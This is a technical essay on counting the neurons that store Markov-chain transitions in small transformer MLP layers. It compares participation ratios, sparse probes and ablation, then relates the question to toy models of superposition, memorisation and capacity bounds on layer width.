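Adding all 256 neurons does not recover the network's prediction. In Gibson and colleagues' graph of the same type of two-layer network, the final readout can receive input from five sources: the embedding of the current state, two attention layers and two MLP layers. The reconstruction curve covers only the last MLP layer. It also omits any constant vector added to that layer's output, because such a vector belongs to no neuron.

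These other contributions can determine the model's prediction. In the 16-layer language model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, the top-ranked word in the residual stream before an MLP layer usually ended up as the model's prediction, and in most of those cases the MLP layer's own top-ranked word was different. When the top word changed, the new one was rarely the MLP layer's top word. More often, it was a word that neither had ranked first.

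For the Markov networks, the importance of the bypass probably varies with N. According to Gibson and colleagues, the second attention layer during pair inference finds earlier visits to the current state and pools the states that followed. This produces an estimate of the row before the last MLP layer acts. At N = 2,048, the last MLP layer may do little more than adjust that estimate, in which case there is no reason to expect its neurons' contributions to add up to the true row.

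Normalising the activations by their maximum makes it hard to tell whether all the neurons in a layer fire weakly or all fire strongly, because both give the same flat curve. Plotting the length of the MLP's total contribution next to that of the other four sources would show whether the layer with the broadest activity also matters least.

### Counting active neurons

Other measures avoid some of these problems. We can try them on three small networks that all produce (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) by averaging: one with a single neuron, one with neurons A to D from the table above, and one with four identical neurons that each output the target.

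| Measure | Single neuron | A, B, C and D | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| r* at a cosine similarity of 0.99 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest set that averages to the target | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Divergence after removing the first neuron (nats) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 |

The participation ratio condenses a list of activations into an effective number of active neurons:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

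The ratio is 1 for a single active neuron and n for n equally active ones. Activations of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give 2.9. If some activations are negative, one would use absolute values or contributions. The ratio needs no threshold and doesn't change when all activations are divided by their maximum, so one could calculate it directly from the sorted activations that Park and colleagues plot.

Many barely active neurons can inflate the participation ratio. In a layer with one neuron at 1 and 255 neurons at 0.05, the ratio is about 115. Another common version of the formula uses squared activations and gives 2.7. Gibson and colleagues use an entropy-based effective number to describe how many positions in a sequence an attention layer attends to. For the example layer, the exponential of the entropy of the activation shares is about 221. Each of these is a legitimate summary, and a claim that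 a code is distributed should hold under all of them.

The participation ratio also doesn't depend on what the neurons write. It is 4 for the four copies, while r* is 1. Whether that counts as distributed storage depends on the purpose, because four neurons carry the transition but each carries all of it.

### Fitting the smallest set

One can also search for the smallest set of neurons that works and fit their weights, instead of taking neurons in a fixed order and using the activations as weights. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) does this with sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property of the input from the activations of at most k neurons. A single neuron is enough to identify the property if accuracy is high at k = 1, but if accuracy keeps improving as k grows, the information is spread across more neurons.

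Finding the best k neurons is hard because a layer of 256 neurons has 2.8 million subsets of three and 8.8 billion subsets of five. The simpler methods score each neuron separately, for instance by how much its average activation differs between inputs with and without the property, and keep the top k. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also use an optimisation algorithm that finds a subset and proves that no other is better. For larger k, they fit a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, refit, and repeat. In every case they refit the weights on the chosen neurons and test the probe on new data. They use these methods for yes-or-no properties, but note that the methods extend to continuous targets such as the probabilities in a row.

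Applying the idea to the Markov network's neuron outputs would be a mistake, however, because a ten-state row has only nine free numbers. By Carathéodory's theorem, if any weighted average of the neuron outputs equals a row, then some weighted average of at most ten of them does too. If weights can also be negative, ten linearly independent outputs can reproduce every possible row, including rows from chains the network has never seen. With a separate fit for each row, ten neurons would therefore suffice at both N = 4 and N = 2,048 because there are ten states, regardless of how the network stores its transitions.

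The probe has to be fitted to activations across many inputs. One could label each position in a set of sequences by whether it calls for a particular transition, then test how many neurons a probe needs to recognise that transition. This number also differs from the number of active neurons. In the four-item distributed code described earlier, A is the only item that leaves the first neuron off, so a probe restricted to one neuron (k = 1) can recognise A perfectly. Sparse probes therefore measure how concentrated the information about a transition is, but not how many neurons contribute to the prediction.

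### Switching neurons off

Ablation addresses the prediction by interfering with some neurons and measuring the effect on the network's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to count the neurons behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and the score m is the logit of the correct verb form ("are") minus the logit of the incorrect one ("is").

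To remove a neuron, they set its activation to its average over a dataset. Setting it to zero is simpler, but may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The average also leaves any constant component in place, so the test isolates the part of the activation that varies with the input. They then compare the score of a chosen set of neurons C, with all others removed, to that of the full model M and to that of a model with everything removed:

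$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ gives a score of 0 to a set that does no better than the empty set. Completeness is the same fraction, computed with C removed and all other neurons kept. An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

About 200 MLP neurons came close to this ideal, but the count depended on how Arora and colleagues ranked them. They estimated each neuron's effect on the score from gradients in two ways, and one required noticeably more neurons than the other for the same result. The choice of units mattered far more, since sets of MLP output coordinates had to be roughly a hundred times as large as sets of neurons. They also counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, so the 200 may include fewer than 200 different neurons.

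Gibson and colleagues apply the same kind of ablation to whole components in the Markov task. They replace the vector that one component sends to another with its average over a batch and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Doing this for individual neurons of the last MLP layer, one transition at a time, would give a count that takes into account the real activations, the softmax, the normalisation and the bypass. Park and colleagues report no such experiment on their neurons.

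A measurement would have to use both faithfulness and completeness, because removing neurons one at a time can miss redundancy. Faithfulness gives the number of neurons that are enough to produce a transition, and completeness gives the number that must be removed to erase it. Removing any one of the four copies leaves the average unchanged, which might suggest that none of them matters. Yet one copy alone gives full faithfulness, and completeness stays at 1 until all four are removed. Neurons A to D are similarly redundant, since A and D suffice, but removing them leaves B and C, which also suffice.

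## What does superposition predict for memorised items?

In their comparison with superposition, Park and colleagues cite two studies of toy models, one on features in general and one on memorised training examples. Neither study used a transformer or a Markov chain, so it isn't obvious what they imply for a layer of 256 neurons.

### Features, directions and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents features of its input as directions in the space of its activations. A feature might be a curved edge in an image, or the mention of a particular person in a text. If feature i has the value $x_i$ and the direction $W_i$, the activation vector is $h = \sum_i x_i W_i$. The next layer can read a feature back by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction. For directions of length 1, this gives

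$$W_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference that, according to the superposition hypothesis, comes with representing more features. Each overlap is small because the directions are almost perpendicular. If the features are also sparse (each is zero on most inputs), only a few terms contribute to the sum on any one input. A nonlinearity after the readout can then remove the weak false signals that remain.

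*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by feature directions rather than neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. This definition excludes local codes that look distributed only because their axes are rotated.

### A network that compresses and restores its input

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues squeezes n features through m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to restore them:

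$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The columns of W are the feature directions, and the same matrix writes the features and reads them back. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

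$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In the basic experiment, n was 20 and m was 5, and each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. On dense data, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen, using the bias to output their average values. As sparsity rose, the network began to represent less important features in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in exactly opposite directions), while the most important features kept their own dimensions for a while. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions, some overlaps became positive, and negative biases appeared. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five features at every level of sparsity.

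Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood also found that the boundaries between the outcomes look quite different with other activation functions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study of the same model, distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. A network that has to reproduce every stored row needs full representation.

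The ReLU matters because of what happens when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues group the loss by the number of active features, and for very sparse data the inputs with a single active feature dominate. If that feature has the value 1, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from reconstructing the active feature poorly, and the second is the loss from interference. In a linear model, every overlap adds its square to the loss, and representing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can prevent a small positive overlap from adding to it as well.

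Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one dimension, h, through the directions +1 and −1. If only one is active, the sign of h identifies it, and a ReLU decoder restores both values exactly. If both are active, they cancel, and the decoder misses both. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². A network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other has an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 for sharing and 0.1 for storing one feature. A linear decoder explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

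### Triangles, pentagons and larger polygons

Three items fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Any two then have an overlap of cos 120°, or −1/2. When only one item is active, with the value 1, its readout is 1 and the other two are −1/2. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to 0, so recovery is exact. But if all three items are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from no activity.

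With five items, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Each item has an overlap of cos 72°, or 0.31, with its two neighbours and cos 144°, or −0.81, with the other two. The ReLU alone can't remove the positive overlaps. The table shows the readouts when only A is active.

| Readout | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
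| Bias of −0.31, then ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Directions 1.2 times as long, bias of −0.45, then ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias removes the false signals but also weakens the true one, and longer vectors make up for the loss. This correction is exact only when the feature is at full strength. If A has the value 0.5, the settings in the last row return 0.28. This error affects graded features but not items that are either present or absent.

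When two items are active at once, the network can make worse errors than weakening a signal. The directions for A and C lie on either side of B's, so their sum points exactly in B's direction. With the settings in the last row, the network outputs 0 for A and C and 0.45 for B, even though A and C are active and B is not.

If only one item is ever active at a time, the same trick works for a polygon with any number of corners. Let T be the number of items and r the length of their vectors. A bias of $-r^2\cos(2\pi/T)$ silences the neighbours, and the active item comes back at full strength if

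$$r^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{T}\right) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{T}{4.4}$$

r is about 9 for the 40 transitions of four chains and about 144 for the 640 transitions of 64 chains, where neighbouring items are only 0.56° apart. Two dimensions can thus hold any number of mutually exclusive items in principle, but as the number of items increases, the weights grow and smaller errors in h are enough to turn one item into another.

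The Markov networks have far more room. Their residual stream has 64 dimensions, and the Welch bound, a classical limit that Shi and colleagues cite, allows overlaps as small as 0.12 among 640 directions in that space. This is a lower limit, and the overlaps in a trained network may be much larger.

To measure how much room an item gets, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature:

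$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. D is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 1/2 for a feature in an antipodal pair. It is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 in the triangle and 2/5 in the pentagon. In both shapes, D times the number of features is 2, the number of dimensions they share.

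In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at these fractions, and the average stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model. The geometry also depends on the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), twelve features with cyclic correlations, like those between the months of the year, formed a circle in a narrow ReLU model and antipodal pairs in one with six or more dimensions.

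### When training examples become features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of superposition to memory. A language model could memorise text by dedicating one neuron to each passage, which detects the passage and triggers its continuation. This lookup table would use up neurons very quickly, but its entries are mutually exclusive, so they seem perfect candidates for superposition.

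Henighan and colleagues trained the toy model on a fixed set of T examples instead of an endless supply. The data had 10,000 equally important features with a sparsity of 0.999, so a typical example had about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1, gave the model two hidden dimensions, and made 50,000 updates, each on the whole training set. Two examples have about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, so the vectors in a small training set are almost perpendicular to each other.

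On small training sets, the 10,000 feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network was representing each example as a feature. Henighan and colleagues call these data-point features, in contrast to the general features that generate the data. They measured the dimensionality of the examples with the same formula, using hidden vectors in place of feature directions, and got m/T, the value expected for a regular polygon.

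The polygon works when no two examples share a feature because all the features of an example can point towards its corner, with lengths proportional to their values. The network then recovers them with the same polygon calculation, using a separate bias for each feature. A feature that occurs in none of the training examples needs no direction, which is why such a network fails on new data.

On large training sets, five general features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. On training sets of intermediate size, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern. The test loss, measured on new examples, rose to a peak in this middle range and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak persisted when Henighan and colleagues averaged over four training sets of each size, and it appeared with more than two hidden dimensions. It was sensitive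 to the length of training and to weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but the numbers differed considerably.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Middle range begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| General features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
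| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Neither Jermyn nor the original team could identify the cause. The evidence that the regimes exist therefore seems stronger than the evidence for any particular boundary between them. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, changed the set-up more, using a tenth as many features and making each ten times as common. The peak still appeared, as it did with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers.

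Jermyn also investigated what determines the training set size at which general features take over. Across very different levels of sparsity, they appeared once the training set contained each feature about ten times. For a sparsity of 0.999, that means about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two figures in the table. The rule held less neatly in networks with more hidden dimensions. Stronger weight decay made no difference, although it should have brought the change forward if the cause were crowding in the polygon, because weight decay limits how long the vectors can grow.

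Repeating an example also affects whether the network memorises it. Two or three copies changed little. But an example that occurred five times in a set of 30,000, a size well within the range where the network learns general features, took one of the pentagon's five corners and displaced a general feature. This case is closer to the Markov task, because every training chain appears thousands of times there, even though sequences almost never repeat.

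Jermyn, Olah and Henighan later revised part of this account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). They trained with many different learning rates and found better solutions in the middle range, so the disorder there came from failed optimisation. A memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Above about 1,000 examples, where a typical example shares a feature with roughly ten others, the network memorised clusters of related examples instead of single ones. The rule of ten occurrences therefore describes where training usually ended up, since general features became the better solution for the training data only with far more examples.

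If stored transitions behave like data-point features, each should get a smaller share of the available dimensions as N grows, as long as the network keeps memorising. This prediction could apply to the networks with 4 and 64 chains, which both ended up using retrieval. It has little bearing on the network with 2,048 chains, which used inference and was more like a toy model that has switched from data-point features to general ones.

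### Why transitions look suited to superposition

At any point in a sequence there is one true chain and one current state, so exactly one of the 10 × N transitions applies. With 64 chains, a given transition is needed about once in 640 positions. If 640 features were independent and each were active that often, two or more would be active together on about 26% of inputs. Two transitions never apply at once, so they are much better suited to sharing neurons than their rarity alone suggests.

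If items are never active together, only the terms with a single active item remain in the toy model's loss formula. In those terms, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss because the ReLU sets them to zero. A and C also cannot be confused with B, since they never occur together. Elhage and colleagues note that a network that has to represent only one item at a time can tolerate extreme superposition, and they found that features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions. Olah makes the same point by counting how many items fit. If items never combine, that number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, although retrieving them requires a nonlinearity.

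The exclusivity is less strict inside the network, because early in a sequence ideal retrieval still blends the rows of several chains. Suppose three chains are stored as a triangle in two dimensions, and the evidence gives chain A a probability of 80% and chain B 20%. The readouts are 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for A and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for B, so the ReLU removes B along with the interference. A network that stores its chains this way would drop the less likely ones too early, unless it gave up some capacity to keep the blend. The problem matters less later in the sequence.

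Confusing two items also matters less than in the toy model if their rows are alike. The toy loss penalises every false signal according to its size and the feature's importance, whereas the Markov network's loss penalises only errors in ten next-state probabilities. Two transitions with nearly the same row could share a code with almost no increase in loss.

### From a linear bottleneck to a layer of neurons

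The toy model compresses its input with a linear map and then restores it, whereas an MLP layer detects patterns with its keys and writes output vectors in response. The toy model's bottleneck corresponds to the residual stream that enters the MLP. Its restoring step, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), has the form of the MLP's hidden layer, with the feature directions as keys and one output unit for each feature. Under this reading, items overlap in the residual stream but each has its own neuron, which is not what the comparison with superposition suggests.

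At N = 64 there are too few neurons for that. Superposition can explain transitions that share neurons only if the overlap is in the hidden layer itself, and we can infer little about that from the polygons. Their two hidden dimensions have no activation function, so nothing distinguishes the axes from any other pair of directions. If item A of the triangle lies along the first axis, it uses one neuron, while B and C use two each. Rotating the triangle by 10° makes all three items use both neurons without changing the network's behaviour. The dimensionality m/T likewise measures a share of the space, which shrinks as items are added, and not the number of neurons that take part in one item. In two dimensions, that number can't exceed two.

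Elhage and colleagues came closer to the MLP case by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

With five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance, each represented feature had its own neuron when the data was dense. At moderate sparsity, the three most important features kept their own neurons, and the other two neurons represented three more features with a binary code. When each feature was active at most 4% of the time, every feature used a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each feature can have its own pair, with each neuron used by four features.

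In this experiment, an item moved from one neuron to several as neurons became shared, which is the pattern Park and colleagues have in mind. However, the change came from varying sparsity, with the number of features held at ten, and the number of neurons per feature did not rise steadily. Some features used three neurons at intermediate sparsity, plus a fourth that marked them as important, but only two on the sparsest data.

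The added ReLU also changes the geometry because it prevents negative activations. The patterns of two items can therefore never point in opposite directions, and the triangle arrangement is impossible. Two pairs of neurons that share a neuron overlap by +1/2, which the readout has to correct with biases or negative weights. The Markov networks use GeLU, which allows slightly negative activations, though a network can avoid them with larger weights.

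Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness of this second model. Copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, so the network learns to bypass it where possible. If the hidden layer has a bias, training moves all the neurons into the positive range, where they behave linearly. They also trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the best one, so the tidy codes show what the architecture permits, but a single training run may not produce them.

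### Storing items and computing with them

Copying tests only storage in superposition, where overlapping codes hold the values of items for a later step to read. In computation in superposition, a layer produces something new from its input using neurons that several tasks share. An MLP that turns "chain 17, state 3" into the right row has to compute, even if its weights already store every row.

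Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which could be positive or negative. The networks had 40 neurons and 100 features of decreasing importance. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a dedicated circuit needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can serve only 20 features this way. On dense data, each neuron served one feature. The first slightly mixed neurons, which served more than one feature, appeared when features were active 10% of the time, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly mixed. Between these levels, the neurons that served the most important features tended to serve only one feature each.

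One mechanism they traced uses unequal weights. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2) and adds half its activation to a's output and twice its activation to b's. When b is −1, the activation is 1/2, so the neuron adds the correct 1 to b's output and only 1/4 to a's. When a is 1, the activation is 2, so it adds the correct 1 to a's output but 4 to b's. Another neuron pushes b's output well below zero whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. A transformer's last MLP layer has no ReLU after its output, and the final softmax gives low scores small probabilities rather than zero.

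Whether training finds shared codes for computation also depends on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a sequence of studies in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network reached a lower loss than one that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed a linear task into the target, and that the advantage disappeared when the linear task was removed.

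Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the clean task. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. To test this interpretation, they moved the activation pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another, and the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. The outputs were too weak, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

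The same neurons and task thus gave either result, depending on how training weighted errors. The Markov networks were trained with a third loss, cross-entropy, which becomes very large when the network gives a low probability to a state that then occurs. Dropping some transitions completely would make this loss large, so cross-entropy may favour sharing, but these experiments did not test it.

A transition can be seen as a logical AND of a chain and a state. Shi and colleagues describe an explicit design by Hänni and colleagues (2024) for computing ANDs with shared neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of a particular pair of inputs, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

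Suppose that a 256-neuron layer receives one clean signal for each chain and each state, and that every neuron is connected to each signal with probability 1/4. A given chain and state then have about 16 neurons in common, and all of these fire when the two are active together. The readout for the correct transition is 1. It averages 1/4 for a transition that shares only the chain or only the state, and 1/16 for one that shares neither. A threshold of 1/2 would usually separate the correct transition from the others.

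With four chains, each neuron in this code serves 2.5 transitions on average, and with 64 chains it serves 40. But each transition uses about 16 neurons in both cases, because that number depends on the width and the connection probability, not on N. Sharing neurons therefore doesn't by itself increase the number used per transition as N grows. That number would grow only if training also produced denser codes at larger N.

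The design has another problem in the last layer, where no threshold follows the readout. If each neuron's output vector is simply the sum of the rows for all the transitions it serves, the wrong rows leak into the prediction along with the right one. At N = 64, 72 other transitions share either the chain or the state with the correct one, and each leaks at about a quarter of full strength. If the rows are unrelated and measured from their average, this leakage alone is about twice as large as the signal. Training could reduce it by adjusting the output vectors so that the errors cancel, but the size of the reduction depends on the layer's width.

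## How wide must the layer be as the transitions multiply?

The simplest layout for the last MLP layer is a lookup table, which gives every transition its own neuron. Suppose the residual stream carries a signal of 1 for the current chain and for the current state, and 0 for every other chain and state. A neuron that adds the signals for chain 17 and state 3, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU is active only when both are present. Its output vector therefore only has to hold the logits for one row.

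Such a table takes 10 × N neurons for N chains. A layer of 256 neurons can hold at most 25 chains, so the largest power of two that fits is N = 16.

| Chains (N) | Transitions | Transitions per neuron | Free probabilities | Weights per free probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0.16 | 360 | 91 |
| 64 | 640 | 2.5 | 5,760 | 5.7 |
| 2,048 | 20,480 | 80 | 184,320 | 0.18 |

The last two columns measure the load on the weights instead of the neurons. Each row has nine free probabilities. The layer has 64 × 256 weights in its keys and the same number in its output vectors, for a total of 32,768 excluding biases.

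### Writing more rows than there are neurons

Beyond 25 chains, some transitions have to share neurons, and sharing restricts what the layer can write. Take T transitions and let A be the table of their activation patterns, with a row for each transition and a column for each of the 256 neurons. Let W list how much each neuron adds to each of the ten logits when its activation is 1. Leaving aside the final normalisation and everything that reaches the readout by other routes, the logits are

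$$Z = AW$$

If the activation patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any choice of logits, some W produces them. But 256 neurons allow at most 256 independent patterns. With 640 transitions, at least 384 patterns are weighted sums of the rest, and their logits are the same weighted sums of the other logits. For example, if one transition's pattern is the sum of two others, its row must be the entry-by-entry product of their rows, rescaled to sum to one, whatever the output vectors are.

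If the rows are unrelated to the patterns, the best choice of W captures on average 256/640, or 40%, of the variance in the logits at N = 64, and 1.25% at N = 2,048. The routes that bypass the neurons, through the 64 dimensions of the residual stream and a constant vector, add at most 65 independent patterns, which raises the figure at N = 64 to about 50%.

This limit holds only while the activation patterns stay fixed. Training also adjusts the keys, so it can shape the patterns to suit the rows. To see how far this can go, consider a layer with one neuron for each combination of a current state i and a next state j:

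$$a_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\big(\ell_n(i,j) + B s_i - B\big)$$

Here $\ell_n(i,j)$ is the logit of state j in chain n's row for state i, shifted so that all logits are positive. The signal $s_i$ is 1 if the current state is i and 0 otherwise, and B is larger than any logit. The neuron's key has weight $\ell_n(i,j)$ on the signal for chain n. If the current state is i, the two Bs cancel and the activation equals the logit. Otherwise the activation is zero. The neuron's output vector raises only the logit of state j, so ten neurons together write the row exactly.

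This layer has 100 neurons whatever N is, and each transition uses ten of them. The residual stream has to widen instead. It needs an independent direction for every chain and every state, so 64 dimensions are enough for 54 chains. The single-neuron test would miss this kind of storage even at N = 4, because each neuron output favours a single next state and hardly resembles any row.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) use a more general form of the same idea in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. Their layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the input. They choose one set of weights at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other. A group of h neurons can then output any chosen number for each of T inputs if h times the input dimension is at least T. In a 64-dimensional stream, 640 transitions need ten gated neurons per logit,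 or 100 in all, and 20,480 transitions need 3,200 in all. An extension covers ordinary MLPs with arbitrarily small error.

The theorem requires inputs in general position, but the inputs for transitions may not meet this condition. If each input is the sum of a chain vector and a state vector, the four inputs that combine two chains with two states are always linearly dependent. The theorem still shows that exact storage can be possible with fewer neurons than transitions.

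### Counting numbers and counting bits

Both designs move the rows from the output vectors into the keys, and the number of weights then becomes the limit. At N = 64 chains, there are 5.7 weights for every free probability. The two numbers are equal at about 364 chains, and at 2,048 chains there are almost six times as many free probabilities as weights.

That doesn't settle whether 2,048 chains fit, because a network can predict well with approximate probabilities, and a single weight can hold several coarse numbers if it is precise enough. Bits are therefore a better unit than numbers. By the earlier estimate, the closest of 256 random rows is on average about 0.15 nats from a given row. Specifying one of the 256 rows takes 8 bits, so 8 bits per transition are enough for that accuracy. Rate–distortion theory, which relates the length of a description to its average error, gives roughly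 23 bits per transition for an error of 0.01 nats.

For 2,048 chains, this comes to about 5 bits per weight at the lower accuracy and 14 at the higher. For 64 chains, even the higher accuracy takes less than half a bit per weight. Judged by the bit count, storage at N = 2,048 looks demanding but possible, although the simple count of free probabilities suggests it is impossible.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) turns this kind of counting into a general lower bound. Suppose Alice sends Bob the weights of a network whose architecture they both know. Bob runs the network on every possible input to find out which function it computes. If the architecture can compute K different functions, Alice can use the weights to send any of K messages, so for almost all of these functions the weights must take up at least log₂ K bits. The argument holds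 for any activation function and any way of sharing neurons, and a second version allows the network to be wrong on a constant fraction of inputs.

Adler and Shavit apply the bound to networks that compute m′ outputs at once, such as the ANDs of m′ pairs of inputs. The weights then need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight has a constant number of bits, the network needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. If the weight matrices are also square, a layer must have at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons.

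The shape is different in the Markov networks. Their residual stream has 64 dimensions at every N, so each extra neuron brings 128 weights, however wide the layer already is. If b bits of each weight are usable and each transition takes 23 bits, a layer of width m that stores everything must satisfy

$$128\,b\,m \ge 230\,N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{1.8\,N}{b}$$

With four usable bits per weight, the minimum is 29 neurons for 64 chains and 920 for 2,048. Park and colleagues contrast superposition with a network that doesn't combine neurons and would need a width proportional to N. By this count, the minimum width is proportional to N in both cases. Combining neurons lowers the cost from 10 neurons per chain to about 0.45, but it can't turn proportional growth into something slower unless the residual stream also gets wider. (The other layers can take over part of the storage, but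 their capacity is limited in the same way.)

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves a bound of the same form for facts. To reach zero loss on F associations, each with M equally likely answers, a network needs at least F log₂ M bits. The paper also explains that parameter counts alone can mislead, because some earlier constructions memorise F labels with only about √F parameters but need about √F bits for each, which still totals about F bits.

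### Recognising a transition with shared neurons

The bounds leave open how the neurons might divide the work. One option is to give each transition a random set of 16 of the 256 neurons. Two such sets share on average

$$\frac{16 \times 16}{256} = 1$$

neuron. To check for a particular transition, a later step averages the activations of its 16 neurons. The average is 1 if the transition is present and about 1/16 if another one is.

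There are about 10²⁵ possible sets, which is more than enough, but the risk is that two transitions get similar sets by chance. The probability that two random sets share eight or more neurons is about 3 in 10 million. With 640 transitions there are 204,480 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps this much is about 6%. With 20,480 transitions there are about 210 million pairs, and about 67 of them would be expected to overlap this much. The number of neurons per transition stays at 16 whatever N is, as with the random connections described earlier.

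However, a real neuron can't respond to an arbitrary collection of transitions, because it receives a weighted sum of the chain and state signals. The closest analogue to a lookup by chain and state is a small handcrafted network for recognising names, which has the same restriction. It receives a first name and a last name as separate signals and detects whether they belong to one of eight famous athletes.

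A lookup table would use eight neurons for this, but the handcrafted network has six. Each neuron has a list of four athletes. It gets +1 from every first and last name on its list and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if both names are on the list. The lists come in three complementary pairs, and each athlete is on one list from each pair, which gives the athlete a three-digit binary code. The network outputs yes if the activations add up to more than 2.5. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, "Peyton Ruth" only two and "Babe Jordan" none. Each additional binary digit takes two more neurons and doubles the number of athletes, so 12 neurons are enough for 64.

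The chain corresponds to the first name and the state to the last name, but each name in the example belongs to a single athlete, whereas every chain occurs with all ten states. One can adapt the code by writing the chain and state numbers in binary. Each neuron is active when one digit of the chain and one digit of the state have a particular pair of values. The state needs four digits and the chain log₂ N, and each pair of digits has four possible combinations of values, so there are 16 log₂ N neurons. Of these, 4 log₂ N are active for each transition.

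| Chains (N) | Width of the lookup table | Width of the binary code | Active neurons per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 64 | 640 | 96 | 24 |
| 2,048 | 20,480 | 176 | 44 |

In this code, the number of neurons per transition rises with N, as it should if Park and colleagues are right, but only by four each time N doubles. The code also becomes more fragile as N grows. A wrong transition can activate up to 20 of the correct transition's 24 neurons at N = 64, and up to 40 of 44 at N = 2,048, so the threshold has to be more precise.

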